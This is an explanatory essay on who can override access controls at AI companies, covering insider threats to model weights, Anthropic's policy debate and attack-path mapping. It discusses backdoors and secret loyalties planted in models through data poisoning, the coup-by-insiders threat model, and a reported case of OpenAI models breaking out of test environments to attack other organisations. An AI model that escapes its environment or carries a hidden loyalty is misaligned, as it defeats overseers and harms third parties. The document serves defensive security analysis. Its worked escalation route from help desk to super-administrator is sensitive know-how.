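# Privileged administrators, emergency access and the auditing of auditors in AI companies

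## Who can override access controls in an AI company, and why it matters

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may read, change or use what a computer system holds. AI companies rely on it above all to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's permission. Most employees can open only some files and have to ask for access to others. A smaller group, the privileged administrators, creates accounts, grants permissions, repairs servers and configures logs. To do this, they need accounts that can change the systems and permissions constraining everyone else.

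Maintaining an access control usually requires the same permissions as overriding it. An engineer who can restore a colleague's lost access can often grant access to herself. A company's leaders may not have these permissions themselves, but they can tell an engineer to override a control for them. Auditors call it management override when leaders use their position to set aside controls that otherwise appear to work.

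### One request for model weights

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) is a fairly concrete public description of the controls between a company's researchers and its model weights. OpenAI expected the details to change, but the sequence of checks is typical enough to use as a guide. Companies divide the administration differently, so the steps below name the staff who usually handle each check, and OpenAI's own division may differ.

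A researcher who wants to read the weights of an unreleased model must first log in. OpenAI used Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, which verifies who a user is and issues the credentials other systems accept. The identity administrators who run it can create accounts, reset logins and move people between groups, and every later check relies on their changes. An identity administrator who registers a new login device for someone else's account can act as that person unless another control prevents it.

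Next she reaches the cluster, the pool of machines that run training jobs. Kubernetes, the software that schedules work across those machines, checks her role against the permissions that cluster administrators have set for each role.

Her role does not cover the storage that holds the weights, so she has to request access. At OpenAI, the request went to AccessManager, an internal service that passed it to the approvers specified in a policy. Access to storage containing weights required more than one approver and expired after a set period unless someone renewed it. OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to the service to suggest narrower roles than the broad ones people tend to request, and humans checked its suggestions. The approvers decide on requests, but the engineers who maintain the service can change the policies that determine who counts as an approver. According to OpenAI's undated job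 advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, those engineers belong to Identity Infrastructure Engineering, a team within the company's security organisation.

Once she has the grant, she opens the storage, which is in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, on a private link that reduces its exposure to the internet. Azure checks her identity and permissions again. Cloud administrators control this layer. An approval in a service like AccessManager must become a permission in the cloud system to take effect, so a cloud administrator who can write that permission directly doesn't need the approval.

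If she then tried to send the weights elsewhere, network rules would block any destination not on a short list of approved ones. Detection tools also monitor for misuse, though OpenAI deliberately withheld their details. Security staff run these tools, so they also choose what raises an alert. Data-centre staff can open the racks that hold the physical machines. Since OpenAI had built on Azure, those staff presumably reported to Microsoft.

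The researcher passed every check honestly, but a list of people who pass the checks is a poor guide to who can get the weights, because the checks are settings that someone can edit. OpenAI kept much of its infrastructure configuration as code and required more than one person to approve a change before anyone merged it into the running version. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder described the general problem in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) by asking whether there is any way that O'Hara could access file X. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara has access to the file, then whether O'Hara may change the specification of who has access, then whether O'Hara may change who may change it, and so on. In current terms, O'Hara's power depends on the whole access policy, the machine-enforced rules about who may do what, including who may change the rules.

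### Why somebody has to hold this power

Some people must be able to override access controls. Staff join, change jobs and leave, and each time someone must grant or remove permissions. Under the Cabinet Office's *Principle of least privilege*, part of the British government's digital handbook, line managers arrange the removal of privileged access that a person no longer needs. Machines also break, and if the approval service is down, no one can use it to approve its own repair. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a system to check every access to every object, explicitly including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when the ordinary checks are least likely to be running.

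Official guidance allows for bypassing access controls when necessary. GCSB's *Privileged Access Management*, a section of New Zealand's government security manual, describes privileged channels as ones that "might circumvent regular controls" but that an organisation deems necessary for reasons of practicality or cost. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, includes an audited override of access controls for situations such as a threat to human life or to an organisation's critical functions. At OpenAI, research also created a need for exceptions, and the company wrote that allowing them was vital in some cases, with other controls to compensate.

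Job titles are a poor guide to who can override access controls and how much power they have. NIST's glossary entry *privileged user* describes someone authorized, and therefore trusted, to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not perform. A help-desk contractor may qualify when a vice-president does not. The *Privileged Users Security Policy* of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sorts privileged roles into tiers by what an attacker would gain from taking one over. Taking over a top-tier role would give an attacker control over the entire organisation. The bottom tier covers first-line support and password resets, which the department rates as limited in impact. That rating holds only if support staff cannot reset the passwords of people in the top tier.

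### The basic vocabulary of limits

Privileged-access management (PAM) means the tools and procedures that grant, limit, record and withdraw administrators' access. Much of it concerns how long access lasts. Standing access is permission that a person holds continuously, even when no task requires it. Just-in-time access is permission for one stated task, and it expires automatically after a set time. The Cabinet Office guidance limits a privileged session to 12 hours. OpenAI's job advertisement lists replacing "broad standing privilege" with narrower access as a goal, which suggests that the company still had some when it wrote the advertisement. Just-in-time access shortens the period in which someone with a stolen laptop or a sudden grudge can do damage. It does much less to stop an administrator who can invent a plausible task and wait for approval.

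A break-glass account is an emergency account that works when normal login or approval fails, so it bypasses some controls. *Protecting how you administer cloud services*, British cyber-security guidance reposted by Bournemouth University, distinguishes this emergency access from high-risk access, which means administering a critical component during normal operation. Both need protection because administrators "are trusted enough to overcome security controls", and an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can overcome those controls too.

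Under a two-person rule, a second authorized person must approve an action before it takes effect. NIST calls this dual authorization and recommends that organizations consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also tells them to weigh the risk of waiting for a second person when public safety demands an immediate response. Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it alone. Suppose an engineer wants to copy a set of model weights. Under a two-person rule, a colleague must approve the command before it runs. Under separation of duties, she can run it alone, but someone else controls the logs, so she cannot also delete the record of what she did. NIST asks for this split between the people who administer access and the people who administer audit.

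Both rely on what Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, they argued, because an organisation can keep the keys apart and make different people responsible for them, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise what the lock protects. They credited R. Needham with making this observation in 1973, and their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. The guarantee applies only "once the mechanism is locked", so it does not protect against someone who can rebuild the lock.

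### Four harms

What could a privileged administrator do with this power? At least four different things, and they call for different permissions.

The most obvious risk is that someone steals the model by copying its weights out of the company. The thief could then train it further to produce a version that ignores its original rules.

In secret use, an insider runs the model on the company's own machines for purposes that nobody else knows about, so the weights never leave. The insider might use a version without the training or filters that make the model refuse harmful requests. Network rules against smuggling data out don't prevent this, because the insider needs only the model's answers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of advanced AI systems inside the companies that build them and warns that it could let power accumulate undetected. The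 paper also acknowledges how little outsiders know about such use, so its scenario is a warning about a gap in oversight, not evidence that anyone has exploited it.

Tampering changes the model itself. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A simple kind of subversion is a backdoor, a trigger phrase that switches on bad behaviour. This is already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A more advanced kind is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. An attacker doesn't need permission to read the weights to tamper with a model. Write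 access to the training data may be enough, and outsiders have managed with less. Banerjee and Aarne report that one security researcher put poisoned text in public code repositories, and it ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. A privileged insider may also be able to tamper with the model after it has been tested, or alter the records that would reveal the change.

The fourth harm is disabling oversight, as when an administrator stops a log, exempts an account from alerts, or locks out an auditor. This does not touch a model and on its own may look like routine maintenance, but it can hide the other three harms. NIST counts "disabling, circumventing, or altering" security controls among the functions that ordinary users must not be able to perform, which leaves open what restrains the people who are allowed to perform them. In a statement for its programme of partnerships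 with governments, OpenAI promises continuous oversight of all personnel with access to its systems and models, a group that includes the people who operate that oversight.

Saltzer and Schroeder divided security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. They counted unauthorized use of a proprietary program as release, which puts theft and secret use in the same category. The distinction matters for an AI company because a defence that stops every outgoing copy can still allow secret use.

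### The argument that a few insiders could seize power

For most companies, the worst an administrator can do is ruin the business. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the stakes could be much larger for AI developers. The report was published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. It starts from the premise that seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, but that sufficiently capable AI systems could do those people's work.

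One risk is that company leaders could use powerful models in secret. When Davidson and his co-authors wrote, employees of AI companies could already use "helpful-only" models with few safety guardrails, months before the public got restricted versions. They expect companies, for good reasons, to tighten access as models become more dangerous. But the restrictions may not bind the people at the top. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and direct more computing power to their own projects. A few people would then have far stronger abilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy than anyone able to check them.

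The other path is tampering, in which an insider arranges for a model that the company uses internally to be trained with a secret loyalty. That model then helps build successors with the same loyalty, which governments and armies eventually deploy. Auditors might miss the loyalty because their tools are weaker than the company's, or because the company shows them too little of the model and its training data. The two paths reinforce each other, since someone with sole use of the best research models could insert a loyalty that others cannot detect.

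The authors openly make a large assumption, that AI will become "much more advanced" than the systems of April 2025 and better than top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power. They noted broad disagreement about whether and when such systems will arrive, but reported that many researchers and industry leaders considered it plausible within five or ten years. They themselves thought it probable enough to be worth examining. Secret loyalties, unlike exclusive access, also require important institutions to come to rely on the affected systems. The authors conceded that planting a loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult at the time, because the deception developers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. They expected both obstacles to shrink, since more advanced models could hide a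 loyalty better and AI systems could do the technical work. Banerjee and Aarne, writing later, still judged that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but thought they might acquire them in the near future. Both judgements apply to particular generations of models and need rechecking with each new one.

Readers who reject the whole coup scenario still have reason to care about administrators, because the risks of theft, simple backdoors and switched-off logs don't depend on any forecast. The scenario mainly makes the consequences of failure worse and extends the concern to leaders as well as engineers. Davidson and his co-authors want security that holds even against senior executives.

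They acknowledge the objection that a leader bent on seizing power could remove the safeguards first. They answer that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove, and that many would-be plotters are probably opportunists who would act only if given an easy chance. The second answer is a conjecture about motives, but a reasonable one, since an engineer who notices that her account already lets her act alone has an easier chance than one who would have to recruit two colleagues.

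Limiting this power therefore starts with choosing which insiders the controls must withstand, because stopping a careless engineer requires very different controls from stopping a chief executive. The next step is to map every account that can grant itself access. Restrictions can then be placed, in order, on administrators' daily work, the emergency accounts that bypass those restrictions, changes to the access rules, and access beneath the software through hardware and the data centre. Counting how many people would have to collude makes sense only after these steps, because the number depends on the route that needs the fewest people. The count must be redone where AI agents take over administrative work. The last step is to examine whether audits reach the company's leadership, who checks the auditors, and how much assurance the whole arrangement can give.

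## Choosing which insiders the controls must withstand

A threat model states which attackers a defence must stop and which it may fail to stop. For insiders, this choice is mostly about how much access and authority a person already has. A company that worries only about employees who cannot read model weights can rely on its approval system to stop them. If it also worries about the engineer who runs the approval system, it needs a control that she cannot change.

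### From the ordinary employee to the cloud provider

An ordinary employee has a badge, a laptop and a login, but no permission to read model weights. She may still have access to other valuable information. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in a story that NDTV republished, that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because the company kept most of its code in one repository. Reuters cited five people familiar with the company's practices. The repository's complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

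An employee can also gather confidential information without taking it from the company's computers. Federal prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, where company staff found it on 30 September 2026. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that he was not authorized to enter the room and that prosecutors say he used a productivity tool to look up executives' locations and meetings. He faces one charge of intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that his attorney denies suggestions of foreign subterfuge, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source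 code or customer data. If the allegations are true, controls on the weights were irrelevant to the attempt because he was trying to record conversations.

In January 2026, a jury convicted a Google employee of theft at this level. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes his indictment, which alleged that he took AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies.

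Rules that keep strangers out do not stop an employee who is authorized to access the weights, so the company has to limit what she can do alone and how fast data can leave. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required two people to authorize access to weights and began restricting outbound traffic from the environments that hold them. Because weights are very large files, a low enough limit would make copying them out so slow that the company could expect to notice, though Anthropic called its limits preliminary. Like other network rules, such limits do not prevent secret use of the model or tampering with it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers who work on training can reach the data and the weights while attracting less attention than an executive would. These researchers may also be able to study the filters that screen training data and write poisoned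 examples that pass.

An administrator who can edit the list of approvers can add an accomplice or a second account of her own. Requiring another person's approval therefore limits her only if someone else controls the list. Two colluding insiders don't need to edit the list, because they can satisfy a two-person rule by agreeing. How much damage they can do depends on their jobs. A researcher and the administrator who keeps the logs can do more than two researchers.

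An executive can give orders to all of these people and influence their careers. The AI company doesn't employ a cloud provider's staff and executives, can't dismiss them, and doesn't run the identity system that governs them.

This ladder is only roughly ordered from less power to more, and a contractor may be at almost any level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a third-party contractor.

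### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders with access

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its public account of the precautions it takes as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, included a security standard under which the company would be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The attackers Anthropic listed included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees.

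Anthropic then narrowed its promise about employees in a revision it called minor. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) records that version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, left two groups outside what the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand: sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state had compromised. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

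Whether it was minor depends on a footnote, which Oliver Habryka later quoted on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic defined "basic insider risk" as risk from an insider with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated insider risk" came from an insider who had persistent access or could request time-limited access. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so an unskilled new engineer who could file an access request would count as sophisticated. The standard therefore covered ordinary employees but left out nearly everyone with more access.

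The exclusion limited what Anthropic promised, but some of its controls went further than that promise. Two-person authorization, for instance, restricts the people whom the footnote excluded. Anthropic also named "more sophisticated insider threats" as an area for further work.

A commenter under Habryka's post asked how a company can be highly protected against criminal groups without claiming to withstand insiders, since these groups commonly break in by taking over an insider's account. Part of the answer is that a hardware login key can stop a thief who has only a password, though it does nothing against an employee who willingly uses their own key. But once an outsider controls the employee's unlocked laptop, the two threats are much the same.

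These definitions come from a policy that Anthropic has since replaced. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite that introduced published Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In the roadmap, Anthropic aims to prevent theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models, and to prevent dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" as well as through its products. These aims cover tampering and secret use, which the older promise about stolen weights did not, but they do not commit the company to withstanding any particular insider.

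Commentators disagree about whether the new approach is an improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that it left almost no meaningful commitments about decisions to release models. The research organisation GovAI was more favourable, concluding in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

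### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Claude, Anthropic's model, runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that this probably put Anthropic in violation of version 2.2. The company had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for teams at the companies hosting its weights. He argued that such a team, with a senior executive's backing, could alter access logs or divert a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice, and would then have almost unlimited physical access to that machine. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights. He cited Anthropic's own paper on the measures data centres would need to prevent this, most of which were not standard practice.

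He didn't think such a theft was likely. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that the written commitment didn't match what the company was doing, though he didn't find the hosting arrangement especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered every deployment environment, including clouds, and that the company had made no exceptions. He could not discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, initially said that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. Karnofsky understood "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorized access, and doubted that their executives would support a theft, at least until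 AI was far more capable.

Habryka answered that the wording concerned access to *systems that process* weights. He estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people had such access, whereas readers he had consulted expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the footnote said something else. On his reading, data-centre staff who can reach the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights are back in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he added that this was not his call and that he didn't know every detail.

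Anthropic's staff first said that the promise didn't apply, then said that Anthropic was keeping it. Outsiders could not check the second claim without partnership details that Clinton was unable to share. The exchange also did not settle whether a provider's top executives count as having authorized access. Another commenter disputed Habryka's technical premise, citing an Amazon design meant to prevent any operator, however senior, from accessing customers' data.

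Karnofsky's best argument was about the purpose of the standard. At that level of AI capability, he was mainly worried about individuals or small groups of terrorists, and theft by a large technology company would not add much to that danger. This is a sound way to choose a threat model, but the answer depends on the harm. For someone worried about a few people gaining exclusive control of powerful AI, a rival's executives are among the most important attackers.

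### Comparing RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research institute, has its own scale for the protection of model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes Security Level 3 on that scale as a standard for disrupting attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders, but not by better-resourced attackers such as states. The article puts the leading AI companies at roughly that level, but this is one commentator's estimate, and the article also lists several security lapses at those companies.

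RAND's Security Level 3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are different standards, despite their similar names. Both concern organised crime, but RAND's level is also meant to address insiders, whereas version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy left out insiders with access. Meeting Anthropic's standard would not by itself show that a company had reached RAND's.

RAND's scale concerns theft. Banerjee and Aarne observe that no equivalent framework defines security levels for protecting a model's integrity. A company could therefore make its weights very hard to steal and still not know how many employees could plant a backdoor in them.

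### Executives, and the difference between a bypass and an order

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because institutions constrain them less than other insiders. Senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would question it. They think the temptation to abuse this position could become unprecedented if AI capabilities advanced suddenly, faster than governance could adapt. Their argument supports the demand by Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought for security that also binds executives.

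Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. These cases show that leaders under pressure sometimes break the law and that their organisations can fail to stop them. They give little indication of how often this happens, and none centred on a leader taking control of a secured computer system. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks on a model's integrity as moderately likely, and attacks by states as more likely. The argument for planning around executives rests on how much they could do and how few obstacles they would face.

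Suppose a chief executive wants to run a guardrail-free model in secret. If her account can grant access, she can grant it to herself. This is a technical bypass, and the company can prevent it by removing that permission. If she has no such permission, she can tell an engineer to request access and two managers to approve it. The approval system works as designed, and the log contains a properly authorized request. Auditors would call both cases management override, but removing her permissions doesn't prevent the second.

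Guarding against a chief executive's orders requires protecting the people who receive them. The company could require approval from someone whose job doesn't depend on the chief executive, or automatically notify the board. It could also protect an engineer who refuses an order. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them. It added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. These additions help an engineer who suspects an order breaks the rules, but only if the company has a rule against what was ordered.

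### Warnings that leaders can decline

Leaders can also weaken security through ordinary decisions, without overriding any control. On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, concerned that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the story, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, the executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

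The Times had seen the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than recollection alone, but it doesn't establish that closer monitoring would have prevented the attacks. Employees told the paper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day choices about security. The story does not accuse any executive of bypassing an access control. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" in improving its practices.

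The NDTV version of the Reuters story says that some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that employees took them to senior leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers stress-test models, even though employees often modified them. OpenAI said that it now conducts such reviews and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. One source said that in August an executive had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, which shows how far a company's security depends on its leaders' priorities.

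### The case for stopping lower down

Controls that withstand more powerful insiders have greater drawbacks. When OpenAI restricted sensitive projects to staff formally admitted to them, the policy frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Reuters found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and encourage new ideas. A company that falls behind because of its precautions may also lose influence over how others build AI.

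Secrecy can make the problem of powerful insiders worse. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of the data filters among teams, but concede that this lowers productivity and concentrates power among the few researchers who understand the whole pipeline. It also leaves fewer colleagues able to notice something wrong. Habryka doubted whether good security at Anthropic was even desirable. If a company develops models in secret, he argued, weak security at least lets outsiders find out what it has built. He called this a terrible substitute for auditing, and it is, because weak security also lets thieves take the weights. But he identified a real problem with controls that shut out everyone except the leadership.

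A company also needs someone in charge. If a model is attacking other people's systems, somebody must be able to stop it without waiting for a committee to meet. If the chief executive can never overrule the head of security, the head of security becomes the main insider risk.

A company can answer much of this objection by separating the power to stop an activity from the power to obtain a capability. An executive could still halt a training run or revoke an account on her own, but would need consent from someone outside her chain of command to copy weights or run a model without guardrails. Switching off logs or monitoring should not count as stopping an activity, because it makes it easier for the executive to act unseen.

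A company can then choose a different level of protection for each harm. It might commit to preventing any single person, administrators included, from copying the weights, while admitting that two colluding administrators could still do it. For secret use, it might include the chief executive from the start among the insiders its controls must withstand. It should describe these people by what they can access and whom they can instruct, because the word "insider" alone does little to specify who is covered, as the dispute over Anthropic's footnote shows.

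## Finding every account that can grant itself access

A company that has decided which kinds of insiders to defend against still has to identify them. It can start with its administrators, but anyone who can take over an administrator's account has the same power, and so does anyone who can take over that person's account. Few of these people appear on a list of administrators.

### Drawing a map of control

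The usual way to find accounts that can grant themselves access is to draw a directed graph, a set of nodes with arrows between some of them. Each node is an account, group, machine or secret such as a key. An arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can take control of B. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) describes company networks this way. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that most large companies use to manage Windows accounts and permissions.

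The graph is G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of arrows. If t is a super-administrator account, the accounts that can grant themselves any access are those with a chain of arrows leading to t. A program can find them by starting at t and following the arrows backwards until it finds no new nodes. Computers do this quickly, even though, according to Ngo, real networks commonly have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of arrows. It is harder to make sure that the graph includes every arrow.

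Ordinary access reviews miss many arrows because reviewers ask who may use what and whether that person needs it. SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025) contrasts this with asking which accounts a person could take over. SpecterOps is a security company that develops BloodHound, a widely used tool for drawing these graphs. Its staff have found companies where every ordinary user was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because the users never exercised that power.

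### What counts as an arrow

Resetting a login is the simplest case, provided the support worker can also register a new login device. If she can reset only the password and the account requires a hardware key, she can't get in, so there is no arrow.

Someone who can add members to a group can add herself, and then she can do whatever the group can do. The group may not exist yet. In July 2024 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual machines on one server. When a company connected ESXi to Active Directory, the software gave full administrative power to any group named "ESX Admins", no matter who had created it. Anyone allowed to create groups could make one with that name and join it, so a review of existing groups would have missed the risk. These servers often host the machines that run Active Directory, so control of them could lead to control of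 the whole network.

A deployment pipeline automatically builds software from a company's code and installs it on the company's machines, which requires powerful credentials. An engineer who can edit the pipeline's instructions can make it run her own commands with those credentials, unless someone else has to approve the edit. Control of the repositories that hold these instructions is a large subject that needs separate treatment.

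Anyone who holds the identity system's signing key can grant themselves access more directly. Many services accept a login token, a short digital pass, if it has a valid signature from the identity system, so the key holder can create a token in anyone's name.

Finally, whoever manages an administrator's laptop can usually act as the administrator, for example by installing software that runs commands while the administrator is logged in. Ngo explains that logging in to a Windows machine can also leave a password, or a scrambled form of it, in memory, where an attacker who controls the machine can collect it. The attacker can then use the accounts of the people logged in to reach other machines, and repeat the process there. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) calls this an identity snowball attack.

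Some of these arrows are harder for an insider to use than others. A support worker can reset a login with a function she already has, but stealing a password from a computer's memory takes malicious software and some skill, and is more likely to trigger an alert. It helps to mark the two kinds separately on the map. Actions that need two people's approval also need their own mark, because neither person can take them alone. The company will need those marks later to work out the minimum coalition, the smallest group that could carry out a forbidden action.

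### From the help desk to the top

Suppose Priya works on a help desk and can reset the login of anyone except a super-administrator. Dan maintains the deployment pipeline, which runs under a service account, an account that software uses in place of a person. Because the pipeline sets up new services, somebody once allowed this service account to add members to any group in the identity system.

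Priya can become a super-administrator in four steps:

1. She resets Dan's login, registers her own device for it and logs in as him.
2. As Dan, she edits the pipeline.
3. The edited pipeline runs her commands under the service account.
4. Those commands add her own account to the super-administrators' group.

Every permission here had a reasonable purpose, and nobody intended Priya to be powerful. The British work and pensions department rates password resets as limited in impact. That rating is justified only if support staff like Priya cannot reset top-tier logins and the people whose logins they can reset have no route to top-tier access.

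Dan would notice the attack when he was locked out, but it might take Priya only a few minutes. The easiest remedy is probably to limit the service account to the groups it needs. Requiring a second engineer to approve pipeline changes would give little protection, because Priya could reset that engineer's login too and approve the change herself.

### Microsoft's tier zero

Microsoft's tier model is meant to rule out such routes in advance. In its original form, as Ngo describes it, tier 0 contains the accounts and machines with full control of Active Directory, tier 1 contains important servers and their administrators, and tier 2 contains ordinary users and workstations. Accounts may control only things in their own tier or below. Highly privileged staff must also not expose their credentials on less protected machines, so Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges*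 recommends automatically blocking them from logging in to those machines.

Both rules follow from what Microsoft calls the clean source principle, under which anything that a system's security depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. So if Priya can reach tier 0, she is in tier 0, whatever her job title. The company must either remove an arrow from her route or protect and supervise her as it would a super-administrator.

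Tier 0 is usually larger than people expect. Semperis, which sells protection for Active Directory, points out that it includes anyone who can change the permissions on the folders that hold privileged accounts. It also includes the server that copies accounts from a company's own network to Microsoft's cloud, and that server's service account.

Microsoft has since extended the model beyond Windows networks. Its *Design an enterprise access architecture* divides a company's systems into three planes. The data and workload plane holds what the business values, and Microsoft's examples include models and intellectual property. The management plane contains the tools for installing and configuring those systems. The control plane, which replaces tier 0, controls who gets access to anything. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* keeps the old rule that nobody should be able to control a higher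 plane from a lower one.

In an AI company, the model weights would be in the data plane and deployment pipelines in the management plane. The control plane would include the identity system and any approval service like OpenAI's AccessManager. Microsoft gives Global Administrator, the super-administrator role in Entra ID, as an example of control-plane access.

### How many accounts can reach the top?

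The available measurements suggest that in many networks, most accounts can grant themselves access. A SpecterOps product datasheet (2025) reports that, on average, over 70% of users in an Active Directory network have at least one path to tier 0. Ngo cites a figure of about 70% from Atkinson, who works at SpecterOps, so both figures probably come from the same finding.

SpecterOps sells a product for closing these paths, so it benefits from reporting a high number. An attacker following a path on the map could also fail, since some steps work only while an administrator is logged in to a particular machine. The figure describes companies in general rather than AI developers, some of which may rely mainly on cloud identity systems with different weaknesses. But even if the figure were ten times too high, a company with 4,000 accounts would have 280 that could gain the highest level of access,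 far more than anyone would deliberately appoint.

More encouragingly, the same company's analysis of 2 billion exploitable relationships found, according to Cyber Defense Magazine, that fixing 0.02% of misconfigurations would mitigate most attacks, because the paths tend to pass through a few choke points. SpecterOps' *3 Foundational Pillars for Attack Path Management* (2022) therefore ranks each path by exposure, the percentage of users and computers that are part of it.

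Exposure is a good measure of the risk from an outsider, who might start from any employee's laptop. It is less useful for administrators, because a company could close 99% of its paths and still leave open the one that starts with its most powerful identity engineer. Ngo adds that some arrows can't be removed because people need those permissions to do their work. The company then has to monitor those permissions or change the work so that people don't need them.

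### What one signing key opened

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributes the intrusion to Storm-0558, a group investigators linked to the Chinese government. The board was a US panel of officials and private experts that investigated major computer intrusions.

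The hackers had one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they could forge login tokens and pose as valid users. They didn't need an account at the State Department or help from anyone who administered one.

The key should not have worked there. Microsoft created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft had been replacing consumer keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after that process contributed to a large cloud outage, and no automatic alert warned staff about old keys that were still valid. Microsoft also kept separate keys for consumers and organisations. According to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), developers of the mail system assumed that a shared software library checked which kind of account a key was for. The library checked only that the signature was genuine, so the system accepted a consumer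 key for an organisation's mail. The board found that these two failures together let the key open essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service anywhere in the world.

How the hackers got the key remains unknown. Microsoft first said the most probable source was a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, that its staff had moved to a less protected network. It corrected this in March 2024 because it had found no crash dump containing the key. One of Microsoft's 46 hypotheses was that an insider stole the key while it was being created. There is no evidence that this happened, but an insider who could read the key would have had the same access as the hackers, and Microsoft lacked the logs to determine how or when anyone took it.

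The board recommended limits that at least one major cloud provider already used. Providers could give each customer a separate key, replace keys automatically, and store them on isolated systems. They could also record every token they issue and reject any that is missing from the record, as Google does where possible. Someone who stole a key would then also need to add the forged token to the record. But the board noted that such a record can't protect third-party services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system.

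### Why somebody always holds the top power

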